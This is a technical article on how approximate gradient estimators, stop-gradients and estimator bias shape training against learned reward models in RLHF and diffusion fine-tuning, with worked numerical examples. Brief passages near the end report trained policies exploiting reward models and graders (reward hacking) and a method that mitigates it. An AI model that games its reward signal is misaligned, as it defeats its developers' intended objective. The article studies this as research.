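# Approximate gradients in training against learned reward models

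## Reward models, exact gradients and stop-gradients

Many language models and image generators have a stage of training in which a second neural network, the reward model, scores their outputs while an optimiser adjusts their parameters to raise the scores. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model is trained on people's judgements. Each adjustment follows a gradient, the vector of an objective's derivatives with respect to the parameters, which points in the direction of fastest increase. A language model can produce far more texts than any computer could sum over, so nobody computes this gradient exactly. Training code instead uses an approximation that takes less computation. The approximation sometimes equals the exact gradient on average, but often it does not, and training may then produce a different model from the one that maximises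 the objective, however good the reward model is.

### From comparisons to an objective

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over outputs y given a prompt x, with parameters θ. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a base model on examples of desirable outputs. The policy starts as this fine-tuned model. A frozen copy serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and training later penalizes the policy for diverging from it. Developers then gather pairs of outputs to the same prompt, ask people or another AI system which output is better, and fit a reward model r(x, y) to those judgments.

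The usual fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference through the sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If y_w is the output that the judge preferred and y_l the other one, the training loss is

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

When two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will split evenly between them. When one leads by 2, it predicts that 88% of judges will prefer that output. The loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, the quality that the judgements reflect and that no one can compute directly.

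Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the KL-regularised objective

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from π_θ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in the penalty is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets its weight. This is the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference policy's outputs. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) analyses both versions.

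For a single prompt the best possible policy has a closed form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) contains a short proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting it into the objective gives J = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_opt ). The policy has no influence on β log Z(x), and the remaining KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the policy equals π_opt. So the optimum is unique, and β log Z(x) is the highest value the objective can take. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate this value, since Z(x) is an average under that policy.

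Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy chooses A with probability 0.2. At β = 0.5, the unnormalised weights are 0.2 · e² ≈ 1.48 for A and 0.8 for B, so the optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.65, and the objective reaches 0.41. At β = 0.1, it chooses A with probability 0.9998. As β goes to zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs that the reference policy can produce, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes.

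A real run may not reach the closed-form solution, which assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. The solution also does not account for the optimiser. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the common algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, optimise surrogates that only approximate this objective.

### The exact gradient has two terms

Write R(y, θ) for a reward that may itself depend on the policy's parameters, and leave the prompt out of the notation. The expected reward is then the sum over all outputs of π_θ(y) · R(y, θ), with θ in both factors. The product rule gives one sum for each factor, and the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π turns the sum that contains ∇π back into an average over samples:

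∇_θ E[ R(y, θ) ] = E[ R(y, θ) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇_θ R(y, θ) ].

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derived this result for any program that mixes random and deterministic steps. The term with log π_θ accounts for changes in how often the policy produces each output, and E[∇_θ R] accounts for changes in the score of a given output.

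With a frozen reward model and no KL penalty, E[∇_θ R] is zero. A KL penalty adds −β log π_θ(y) to R, which makes R depend on θ. The expectation is still zero because the probabilities sum to one, although individual samples of ∇_θ R are not. If developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs, E[∇_θ R] can be substantial. The part of it that arises through the retraining is the parameter-steering term.

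To estimate the term with log π_θ, the code samples outputs, scores them, and averages R · ∇ log π_θ. This estimator is called the score-function gradient, REINFORCE, or the policy gradient, and it works with any reward that returns a number, including a black box. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward usually reduces the noise without changing the estimate's expected value.

The score-function method requires that the set of possible outputs not depend on the parameters. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, give the example of a number x drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The average of x is θ/2, so the true gradient is 1/2, but the score-function formula gives −1/2. A language model meets the condition because it gives every token a positive probability, provided that the sampler does not cut off the tail of the distribution.

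There is another route to the same exact gradient when the output is a smooth function of the parameters and some noise, y = g(θ, ε), and the distribution of ε contains no parameters. A normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ has this form, y = μ + σε, and so does an image generator that turns random noise into a picture. The parameters have moved out of the distribution and into the function, so the derivative can go inside the average:

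∇_θ E[ R(g(θ, ε)) ] = E[ ∂R/∂y · ∂g/∂θ ].

This is the pathwise gradient. It requires the derivative of the reward model with respect to the output, whereas the score-function gradient requires only the reward model's score. It also requires R(g(θ, ε)) to vary continuously with θ for each value of the noise. If the reward also depends on θ directly, the gradient has an additional ∂R/∂θ term.

The pathwise and score-function estimators have the same expected value but can differ greatly in variance. Let y be normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and let the cost be (y − k)². The exact gradient in μ is 2(μ − k). When μ is 1 away from k, a single pathwise sample has variance 4, and a single score-function sample without a baseline has variance 30. When μ is 4 away, the variances are 4 and 495. Mohamed and colleagues plot this family of costs and others and find that neither estimator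 is always less noisy. For some sharply peaked costs, the pathwise gradient is noisier. Schulman and colleagues report that, in general, score-function variance grows with the dimension of the sampled variable, often linearly, while pathwise variance grows when the reward is rough.

### Automatic differentiation and the sampling step

Training code computes derivatives by automatic differentiation, which records a program's elementary operations (additions, multiplications, exponentials) and applies the chain rule to each. For deterministic programs the result is exact. The chain rule cannot be applied to a draw from a discrete distribution, because the draw returns an integer, such as a token index, that is not a differentiable function of the probabilities. *Probability distributions*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library PyTorch, states that direct backpropagation through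 random samples is impossible and offers score-function and pathwise constructions instead.

For the two-answer policy, let p = σ(z) be the probability of answer A, where the logit z is the policy's only parameter. The expected reward is p, and its derivative in z is p(1 − p), or 0.16 at p = 0.2. If the code samples an answer, looks up its reward and differentiates that reward, it gets zero for every sample because the reward is a constant, either 1 or 0. Averaging more samples still gives zero. The score-function estimate gives the correct gradient on average, because A is sampled with probability p and contributes 1 · (1 − p), while B contributes nothing, so the average is p(1 − p). With the KL penalty included, the exact gradient becomes p(1 − p) · [1 − β(z − z_ref)], where z_ref is the reference policy's logit. This gradient is zero at z = z_ref + 1/β, which matches the closed-form optimum.

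*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) explains why the gradient goes missing when a program makes discrete random choices. A program can flip a biased coin by drawing a uniform random number and returning heads if the number falls in the top fraction p of the range. If p rises by a tiny amount δ, almost every draw gives the same result as before, but with probability δ the coin changes from tails to heads. The derivative for a given draw is therefore almost surely 0, while the average changes at rate 1. Differentiating draw by draw misses this change because it comes entirely from rare, large jumps.

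A wrong gradient is easy to notice when it is exactly zero, but *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case where it looks normal. A coin lands heads with probability θ, and the loss is 0 on heads and −θ/2 on tails. The expected loss is (θ² − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.5. Automatic differentiation of the program returns 0 on heads and −1/2 on tails, so its average is −(1 − θ)/2. This is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so gradient descent moves θ past 0.5 towards 1, where the expected loss is back at zero. The software computes E[∇_θ R] correctly but omits the score-function term, which is θ/2 here.

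### Stop-gradients

Programmers can also break the chain of derivatives on purpose with a stop-gradient, written sg[·] here. It returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, and the backward pass treats the result as a constant. The documentation of JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, illustrates it with the function x² at x = 3. The function returns 9 with or without a stop-gradient around x, but adding the stop-gradient changes the gradient from 6 to 0.

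One use of the operation is to obtain the exact gradient. Differentiating

sg[ R(y, θ) ] · log π_θ(y) + R(y, θ)

gives an unbiased estimate of both terms of the exact gradient. Schulman and colleagues call such an expression a surrogate loss, and Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, extend it to estimators with baselines and learned value functions. Its numerical value is no measure of progress; only its derivative matters. Without the stop-gradient, the product rule would add a spurious term, log π_θ(y) · ∇_θ R(y, θ), whenever the reward depends on θ.

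The other use of a stop-gradient is to discard a dependence that the stated loss has. JAX's tutorial *Higher-order derivatives* gives the example of temporal-difference learning, which trains a network to predict future reward. The prediction for one state should match a target equal to the observed reward plus the network's prediction for the next state. The method treats the target as fixed although it depends on the same parameters, and the tutorial notes that the resulting update is not the gradient of any loss function. For its sample transition, the full derivative is (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) and the derivative with the stop-gradient is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2). The loss on that transition is the same in both cases, but the first parameter moves in the opposite direction. The loss as written does not determine where such updates converge.

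### Three faults that look alike in a run

When a training run goes wrong, people usually judge that the outputs have stopped improving or are getting worse. Reward-model error, estimator bias and estimator variance can each cause this, and each needs a different fix.

Reward-model error is a disagreement between the proxy reward and the true reward. If the reward model scores answer A higher but people prefer answer B, training with the exact gradient still raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.65 at β = 0.5, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. A better gradient estimate only makes the policy reach this outcome more reliably.

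Estimator bias is the difference between the average of the estimated gradient and the exact gradient. Neither larger batches nor a more accurate reward model reduces it. Estimator variance is the scatter of the estimates around their average, and it shrinks with more samples. For the two-answer policy at p = 0.2, a single score-function estimate is 0.8 one time in five and 0 otherwise, which gives a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.32, twice the gradient. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.032. A baseline equal to the mean reward, 0.2, lowers the single-sample standard deviation to 0.24.

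Bias and variance often trade against each other. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because they allow convergence guarantees, but grant that biased ones can be useful with more care. A smooth training curve is weak evidence that the gradient is correct, because an incorrect gradient can also have low variance. For example, the derivative of the sampled reward is always zero, so it has no variance.

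A run can also be slow without any of these faults. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce, the objective is flat and progress is slow even with exact gradients. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance, which is the variance of scores across the policy's outputs, not of the gradient estimate. For example, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank two answers correctly, but at p = 0.2 they give a gradient of 0.0032, compared with 0.16 for scores of 1 and 0. Rescaling the scores would fix this example, but not a reward model that separates only outputs the policy hardly ever produces. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy reward with a wider spread could even give better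 results than training on the true reward.

### Approximations and the terms they change

| Approximation | What it drops or replaces |
|---|---|
| Straight-through estimator | Replaces the derivative of a discrete sampling step with that of a smooth function, often the identity |
| Relaxed sampling (Gumbel-softmax) | Replaces the discrete output with a continuous blend of the options |
| Truncated backpropagation | Drops the part of the pathwise gradient that runs through some of the generation steps |
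| Stop-gradient in the KL penalty | Drops one of the two terms of the penalty's gradient, depending on its position |
| Clipping | Replaces the weight of some samples in the score-function term with zero or a cap |
| Reward normalisation | Replaces R with a rescaled reward whose scale depends on the current batch |
| Stale samples | Replaces the average over the current policy with an average over an older copy |
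| Treating a policy-dependent reward as fixed | Drops E[∇_θ R], including any parameter-steering term |

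## How to find what an approximate gradient optimises

Each approximation in the table above changes a term that one can write down, so it is often possible to work out on paper where training will end up. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the exact gradient of the stated objective, with both of its terms.
2. Mark every term that the code drops, replaces or holds constant.
3. Average the update that the code really makes over everything random in it.
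4. Find where this average is zero, including limits in which a parameter grows for ever, and check which of these points attract the policy.
5. Ask whether the average update is the gradient of any function at all.

The coin program of Lew and colleagues is small enough to take through all five. Automatic differentiation drops the score-function term. The remaining term averages −(1 − θ)/2, which is zero only at θ = 1, where descent ends up. This average is the exact derivative of (1 − θ)²/4, so descent minimises that function instead of the expected loss.

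The fifth step always succeeds with a single parameter, because every continuous function of one variable is the derivative of some function, but it can fail with two or more. Skipping the averaging in step 3 is easy but risky. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes a KL penalty whose gradient averages to zero even though individual samples are not zero, so β has no effect on the expected update.

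### Biases that leave the end point unchanged

Write the average update as u(θ) = ∇J(θ) + b(θ), where b is the estimator bias. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, bound the bias with two constants:

‖b(θ)‖² ≤ m · ‖∇J(θ)‖² + ζ².

The constant m covers the part of the bias that shrinks along with the exact gradient, and ζ covers the part that does not.

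If ζ is zero and m is below 1, the bias is always shorter than the exact gradient. The update then has a positive inner product with the exact gradient, so a small enough step still raises the objective. Training reaches the same kind of stationary policy as it would with the exact gradient, but can take up to 1/(1 − m) times as long, or the square of that factor when sampling noise dominates. For example, top-k compression reduces communication between machines by sending only the k largest of the gradient's d components, and its m is at most (d − k)/d. Sending a tenth of the components could therefore take ten times as many steps to reach the same kind of policy.

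A positive inner product between the update and the gradient ∇J is not quite sufficient by itself. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) restates a sufficient condition from the optimisation literature, which requires the inner product to be at least c₁‖∇J‖² and the update's length to be at most c₂‖∇J‖, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. Together these bounds force the update to be zero exactly where the gradient is zero. A run with a fixed budget of steps may still finish at a different policy, because it stops before reaching a point where the gradient is zero.

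### How far a persistent bias moves the optimum

When ζ is not zero, the policy comes to rest where the exact gradient equals −b. Let θ* be the true optimum and H the Hessian of the objective there, the matrix of its second derivatives. Near θ* the exact gradient is approximately H(θ − θ*). If b changes little over the distance, setting the update to zero gives

θ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ b.

In one dimension, H at a maximum is minus the curvature, and a bias in the gradient moves the optimum by the bias divided by the curvature. A bias of 0.1 moves it by 0.1 where the curvature is 1, and by 2 where the curvature is 0.05. In many dimensions, the same division applies along each principal axis of H. If two axes have curvatures 1 and 0.05 and the bias is 0.1 along both, the optimum moves by (0.1, 2), almost entirely along the flatter axis.

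The objective falls short of its optimum by b²/(2 × curvature), which is 0.005 in the steep direction and 0.1 in the flat one. Ajalloeian and Stich prove a matching bound for a broad class of objectives. After long training, the shortfall is at most ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) plus a noise term, where μ corresponds to the smallest curvature. A smaller step size reduces the noise term but not the bias term.

Such a shift is easy to miss because it barely changes the reward curve. Here, moving by 2 is a large change in the policy, but it lowers the objective by only 0.1. The true reward may fall by much more, since people can judge two outputs very differently even when the reward model scores them almost equally.

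The two-answer policy from the previous section shows how flat directions arise. Its exact gradient is p(1 − p) · [1 − β(z − z_ref)], so the curvature at the optimum is β · p(1 − p). At β = 0.5 this is 0.114. The formula predicts that a constant bias of 0.01 moves the logit by 0.088. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.090, which raises the probability of answer A from 0.65 to 0.67. At β = 0.1 the optimal policy is nearly deterministic and the curvature is only 0.000018. The formula then gives a shift of about 550, far outside the range where it is valid. Past the old optimum, the exact gradient is never large enough to cancel a bias of 0.01, so no stationary policy exists and the logit grows without limit.

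Ajalloeian and Stich give a similar case with a loss that is quadratic near its minimum and has slope 1 further out. A constant error of −2 in the gradient sends the parameter to infinity at any step size, while the unbiased method converges to zero.

A bias that fades as the policy becomes deterministic is much less dangerous. Suppose the bias is 0.01 · p(1 − p), which happens if the code overstates the reward gap between the answers by 0.01. The factor p(1 − p) then cancels, and the logit moves by 0.01/β, or 0.1 at β = 0.1. If the bias is a fixed fraction of the whole exact gradient, it vanishes at the optimum and the end point does not move. The size of an approximation's bias near the optimum, relative to the curvature there, therefore matters more than its size at the start of training.

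Changing the optimiser does not remove the effect of gradient bias. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) studies Adagrad and RMSProp, which rescale each parameter's step using the size of its past gradients. It proves that both methods converge at a rate of log n/√n over n steps, up to an added error term that depends on the bias and disappears only if the bias does.

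The formula is also local, and if the objective has several peaks, a bias can change which one the policy settles on. In a one-dimensional simulation, *Bayesian interpretation of SGD as Ito process* (2019) found that a slight change in the gradient bias could significantly change the point of convergence, and that smaller steps made the effect stronger.

### Updates that follow another objective, or none

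Some approximate gradients follow the true gradient of a different objective. A common way to estimate a gradient without derivatives is to compare a function's values at two nearby random points. Ajalloeian and Stich cite the result that this estimate, though biased for the original function, is unbiased for a smoothed copy of it. One common way of coding the KL penalty also changes the objective, because at each token it follows the gradient of the forward KL instead of the reverse KL. Once the new objective is known, the usual guarantees for gradient ascent apply to it, but its optimum may still not be desirable.

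Differentiating the average update u shows whether such an objective exists. If u is the gradient of some function Φ, then its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each u_i with respect to each θ_j, consists of second derivatives of Φ. These do not depend on the order of differentiation, so the Jacobian must be symmetric. If it is asymmetric at some point, no such Φ exists around that point. If it is symmetric throughout parameter space, a suitable Φ exists.

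*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example of what can happen without one. Two players each control one number, x and y, and minimise xy and −xy respectively. Descent moves the pair in the direction (−y, x), which is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y). The Jacobian has entries −1 and 1 off the diagonal and zeros on it, so it is as asymmetric as possible. With infinitely small steps, the pair circles the origin for ever. Each step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η², so at η = 0.1 the distance doubles in about 140 steps. Training therefore never reaches the origin, where the update is zero.

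Any Jacobian is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix, and Letcher and colleagues use this to separate gradient-like behaviour from rotation. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) states that the update itself cannot, in general, be split in the same way into the gradient of one function plus a pure rotation.

An equivalent test, which needs no second derivatives, is to add up the update along a closed loop in parameter space. For a true gradient the total is zero, because the loop ends at the same loss it started from. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) applies the test to a small network in which the backward pass uses a flatter sigmoid than the forward pass. Around a circle, the exact derivative summed to zero, but the substitute's total stayed nonzero however finely the loop was divided,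 so the substitute is not the gradient of any loss.

In the same network, the substitute derivative even has the wrong sign. Increasing the weight w raises the output through one path and lowers it through another. With the steep sigmoid of the forward pass, the lowering path is almost saturated. The raising and lowering contributions are in the ratio 0.0035 to 0.0007, so the derivative is positive. With the flatter sigmoid, the ratio is 0.011 to 0.017, so the derivative is negative.

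### The discounted policy gradient

The best-known update that is not the gradient of any objective comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy takes a sequence of actions and may earn a reward after each. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. In the exact gradient of the discounted return, γ discounts the rewards that follow each action when computing that action's value, and it also appears as an outer factor γ^t on the term for step t. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library and found that all of them leave out the outer factor. Only one of the eight original papers mentions the omission.

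Their counterexample has two states. In state 1, one action leads to state 2 and the other ends the episode. In state 2, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. Separate parameters θ₁ and θ₂ set the probabilities of the better action, σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂). The average update without the outer factor is

u₁ = γ · σ′(θ₁) · σ(θ₂),  u₂ = σ(θ₁) · σ′(θ₂).

The derivative of u₁ with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and the derivative of u₂ with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive everywhere when γ is below 1, so no function has this update as its gradient, even in a small region.

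The asymmetry does little harm in this example. For any γ above zero, both components have the same sign as in the exact gradient, so the policy still approaches the best one, though θ₁ moves more slowly relative to θ₂.

In another example from Nota and Thomas, with a far worse outcome, γ is 0 and one parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. At the first step, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. At the second step, action 1 earns −2 and then leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 and then leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best whether one counts only the first reward or all of them. The exact discounted gradient gives the second step zero weight. Dropping the outer factor gives that step full weight, but still counts only its immediate reward. The two steps then contribute 2p(1 − p) and −4p(1 − p) to the gradient. Their sum is negative whenever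 0 < p < 1, so p falls towards 0. The policy's return approaches −99, the lowest possible, although always choosing action 1 would earn 99.

This update has only one parameter, so it passes the Jacobian test, and it is the exact gradient of −2p. An update can therefore lead to the best policy without having an objective, or to the worst policy despite having one. The Jacobian test determines whether gradient-ascent guarantees apply, but finding where training goes requires examining the update's zeros and limits.

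Nota and Thomas revised their paper in October 2026, correcting several mathematical statements but keeping the main result and both examples. They claim only that the update *need not* be a gradient. The missing factor makes no difference when γ = 1, because it equals 1, or in one-step episodes, where there is nothing to discount. The KL-regularised objective in the previous section has no discount, so a run that optimises it with γ = 1 avoids this particular problem. The result is also consistent with PPO and similar algorithms optimising surrogate losses. Each loss has a gradient while its batch of data is fixed, but the batch changes with the policy, so there may be no single function that the whole run optimises.

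Later work suggests the omission is less serious than it seemed, at least for γ near 1. Nota showed that the update equals the exact gradient of the *undiscounted* return minus an explicit term proportional to 1 − γ. The dropped term accounts for how the policy changes the states it visits. If γ rises to 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks, the bias fades and the usual convergence guarantee holds again.

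*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the biased update still reaches the global optimum when each state has its own parameters and every state can occur at the start of an episode, though it may get there faster or slower than the exact update. Late in training, the ratio of the biased update's error to the exact update's error tends to the average over states of d_γ(s)/d(s), where d_γ(s) is the discounted share of visits to a state and d(s) is the undiscounted share, both under the optimal policy. With two states whose discounted shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and whose undiscounted shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.44. Swapping the two sets of shares reduces it to 0.81.

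The proof of global convergence does not cover neural networks, which share parameters between states, as the −99 example does. For such policies, Wang and colleagues guarantee only that the squared length of the exact gradient repeatedly falls to a level of order (1 − γ)². This bound is tight at γ = 0.999 but too loose to be useful at γ = 0. In their experiments on three control tasks, small networks at low γ often learned faster with the biased update than with the corrected one.

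### Can a bias help when the reward model is wrong?

If the reward model is wrong, its exact optimum is not the best policy, and an update that stops short of it or drifts elsewhere might do better. Bias sometimes acts as regularisation, meaning that it keeps a model from fitting its training signal too closely. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several temporal-difference methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term to the loss. How well this regularisation worked depended strongly on the data. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, interpret the missing outer discount factor as an auxiliary task. According to Wang and colleagues, standard PPO outperformed a version with the factor restored on some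 of the tasks in that paper's experiments.

The shift formula gives the condition under which a bias helps. Let e be the gradient of the proxy's error, which is the gradient of the stated objective minus the gradient of the true objective (the same objective with the true reward). At the proxy's optimum, the gradient of the true objective is −e, so moving the policy by −H⁻¹b changes the true objective by about eᵀH⁻¹b. In one dimension, where H is negative, this change is an improvement only if b and e have opposite signs.

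Suppose the proxy objective is −(θ − 1)²/2 and the true one is −θ²/2. Exact training ends at θ = 1, where the true objective is −0.5. A gradient bias of −0.3 moves the end point to 0.7 and improves the true objective to −0.245. A bias of +0.3 moves it to 1.3 and worsens the true objective to −0.845. If both signs are equally likely, the average is −0.545, slightly worse than with no bias. Similarly, with many parameters, a bias unrelated to the proxy's error gains nothing on average to first order, and the curvature of the true objective makes the average change a loss. Some runs will still come out better, but because of luck rather than the estimator.

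A bias that only slows training can also look beneficial, because after the same number of steps the slower run is closer to the reference policy and has exploited the reward model less. Stopping the run with exact gradients earlier, or raising β, would also restrain the policy, and people can see and adjust those settings directly.

Biasing the gradient can help when there is evidence about where the reward model fails. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a connection between a reward model's accuracy and the flatness of the optimum that training reaches. They found that gradient size and reward model accuracy were correlated in practice, then deliberately biased training towards flatter regions. The resulting policies won more comparisons judged by a GPT model, and they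 did not learn to exploit the grader in mathematical tasks graded by a language model. Unlike an approximation chosen to save memory, this bias has a measured relation to the reward model's errors. However, by the −H⁻¹b formula, any other bias left in the update moves the policy furthest in flat regions.

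## Choosing between sampling and backpropagation through the reward model

A developer first has to choose whether to use only the reward model's scores, as in the score-function gradient, or also its derivatives, as in the pathwise gradient. Both methods estimate the same exact gradient when they apply, so the choice depends on how much compute they need, how noisy their estimates are, and what happens when the reward is rough.

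### What each route requires

Language-model training mostly uses score-function methods such as PPO because tokens are discrete. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. If the reward is differentiable, they can be trained either with score-function methods or by backpropagating through the reward model.

In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rate PPO as more memory-efficient than reward backpropagation but much slower. Backpropagation needs more memory because it stores intermediate results from the generation steps for the backward pass. Developers can reduce the memory needed by splitting batches or by backpropagating through only some of the steps, though the second method introduces bias. If the real reward is a black box, they must also train a differentiable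 network to imitate it, which adds further errors.

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) bounds the variance of the score-function gradient for a policy that adds normal noise of standard deviation σ to its actions. The bound is proportional to Hn/(Nσ²), where H is the number of steps, n the dimension of each action and N the number of samples. It also depends on the size of the reward but not on the reward's derivatives, whereas the variance of the pathwise gradient depends directly on those derivatives.

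A linear reward shows the effect of dimension. Let the output be a list of d numbers, each with independent normal noise, and let the reward be c · y for a fixed vector c. Every pathwise sample equals the exact gradient, c. A score-function sample that uses the mean reward as its baseline has a total variance of (d + 1)‖c‖². For an output of 10,000 numbers, about 10,000 samples must be averaged to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient.

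### Accurate scores with inaccurate slopes

Reward models learn from comparisons between outputs, and the training loss has no term for the gradient of the score with respect to the output. A model can therefore match people's judgements closely and still have almost useless gradients.

Suppose the output is a single number y, the true reward is y, and the reward model gives y + 0.01 sin(1000y). The score is never wrong by more than 0.01, so the model ranks any two outputs correctly if they differ by more than 0.02. The true slope is 1 everywhere, but the reward model's slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000y), which swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign for 47% of outputs.

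Now let the policy draw y from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 0.01. This random variation, called exploration noise, spreads the outputs over several periods of the ripple. Averaging multiplies the ripple by exp(−(1000 × 0.01)²/2), or about 2 × 10⁻²², so both estimators have an expected gradient of 1 in θ. The ripple still adds noise, with a standard deviation of about 7 for a pathwise sample and 0.7 for a score-function sample. The total noise, with the mean reward as the baseline, is as follows:

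| Reward | Pathwise: standard deviation | Pathwise: samples for an error of 0.1 | Score-function: standard deviation | Score-function: samples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 200 |
| y + 0.01 sin(1000y) | 7.07 | 5,000 | 1.58 | 250 |

The ripple barely affects the score-function estimate, but it makes the pathwise estimate, which would otherwise be the better choice, the worse one. The baseline is essential here because without it, a mean reward of 1 would add noise of standard deviation 100 to each score-function sample.

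For a ripple of height a and frequency ω, the standard deviations are about aω/√2 for the pathwise gradient and a/(σ√2) for the score-function gradient, as long as the noise covers at least a full period. The pathwise standard deviation is therefore larger by a factor of ωσ, which is 10 in the example. Reducing the exploration noise lowers this factor, but it also leaves more of the ripple in the expected reward. At σ = 0.001 the expected gradient is 1 + 6.1 cos(1000θ), and both estimators follow the ripple because it is now part of the objective.

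With no exploration noise, the score-function gradient is undefined, but a developer can still differentiate the reward at the policy's single output. Small steps along this derivative climb to the nearest peak of the ripple. The peaks are 0.0063 apart, so y moves by at most 0.0033 before stopping, although the true reward increases without limit. From 47% of starting points, y moves in the wrong direction.

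Random input noise does not always smooth the reward in this way. The policy above has one parameter, which shifts all of its outputs together. A large image generator may be able to shift the output for each noise input separately, so that every output moves to the nearest peak in the proxy reward. This raises the expected proxy reward, and an exact gradient would eventually lead to the same improvement.

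### Rewards with steps

A jump in the reward is worse than a ripple because it biases the pathwise gradient. In the simplest example from Suh and colleagues, the reward is 0 when y is negative and 1 otherwise. If y is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, raising the mean increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.40. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the pathwise samples are all zero and have zero variance. The score-function gradient has the correct mean and, with a baseline of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.30. As with the coin in the first section, the expected reward changes only because samples cross from one outcome to the other.

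Pass/fail rewards have such jumps. A neural reward model is usually continuous, but steep sections cause nearly the same problem. If a ramp of width 0.001 replaces the jump, the pathwise gradient is unbiased again. The slope is 1,000 on the ramp and zero elsewhere, and a sample lands on the ramp with probability 0.0004. A batch of 100 samples therefore misses the ramp 96% of the time and gives a gradient of exactly zero, with no variance across the samples. In the other batches, the average is at least 10, or 25 times the true gradient. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias*, meaning that the estimate is correct over infinitely many samples but wrong in the same way in most batches of a realistic size.

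They found that pathwise and score-function estimators could lead to different end points. In one task, the optimiser had to throw a ball as far as possible past a wall. Pathwise updates stalled in a flat region of the objective, while score-function updates found the optimum. In another, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Pathwise updates moved the aim so far that the ball missed the bar, and the optimiser never recovered.

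The pathwise gradient did better than the score-function gradient when the physics was smooth. In a task where one block pushes another, it did better when the contact between them behaved like a soft spring and worse when the spring was 100 times stiffer. For a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, its variance exceeded that of the score-function gradient as the simulation grew longer, because the derivatives of successive steps multiply. Generators that work in many steps can have the same problem.

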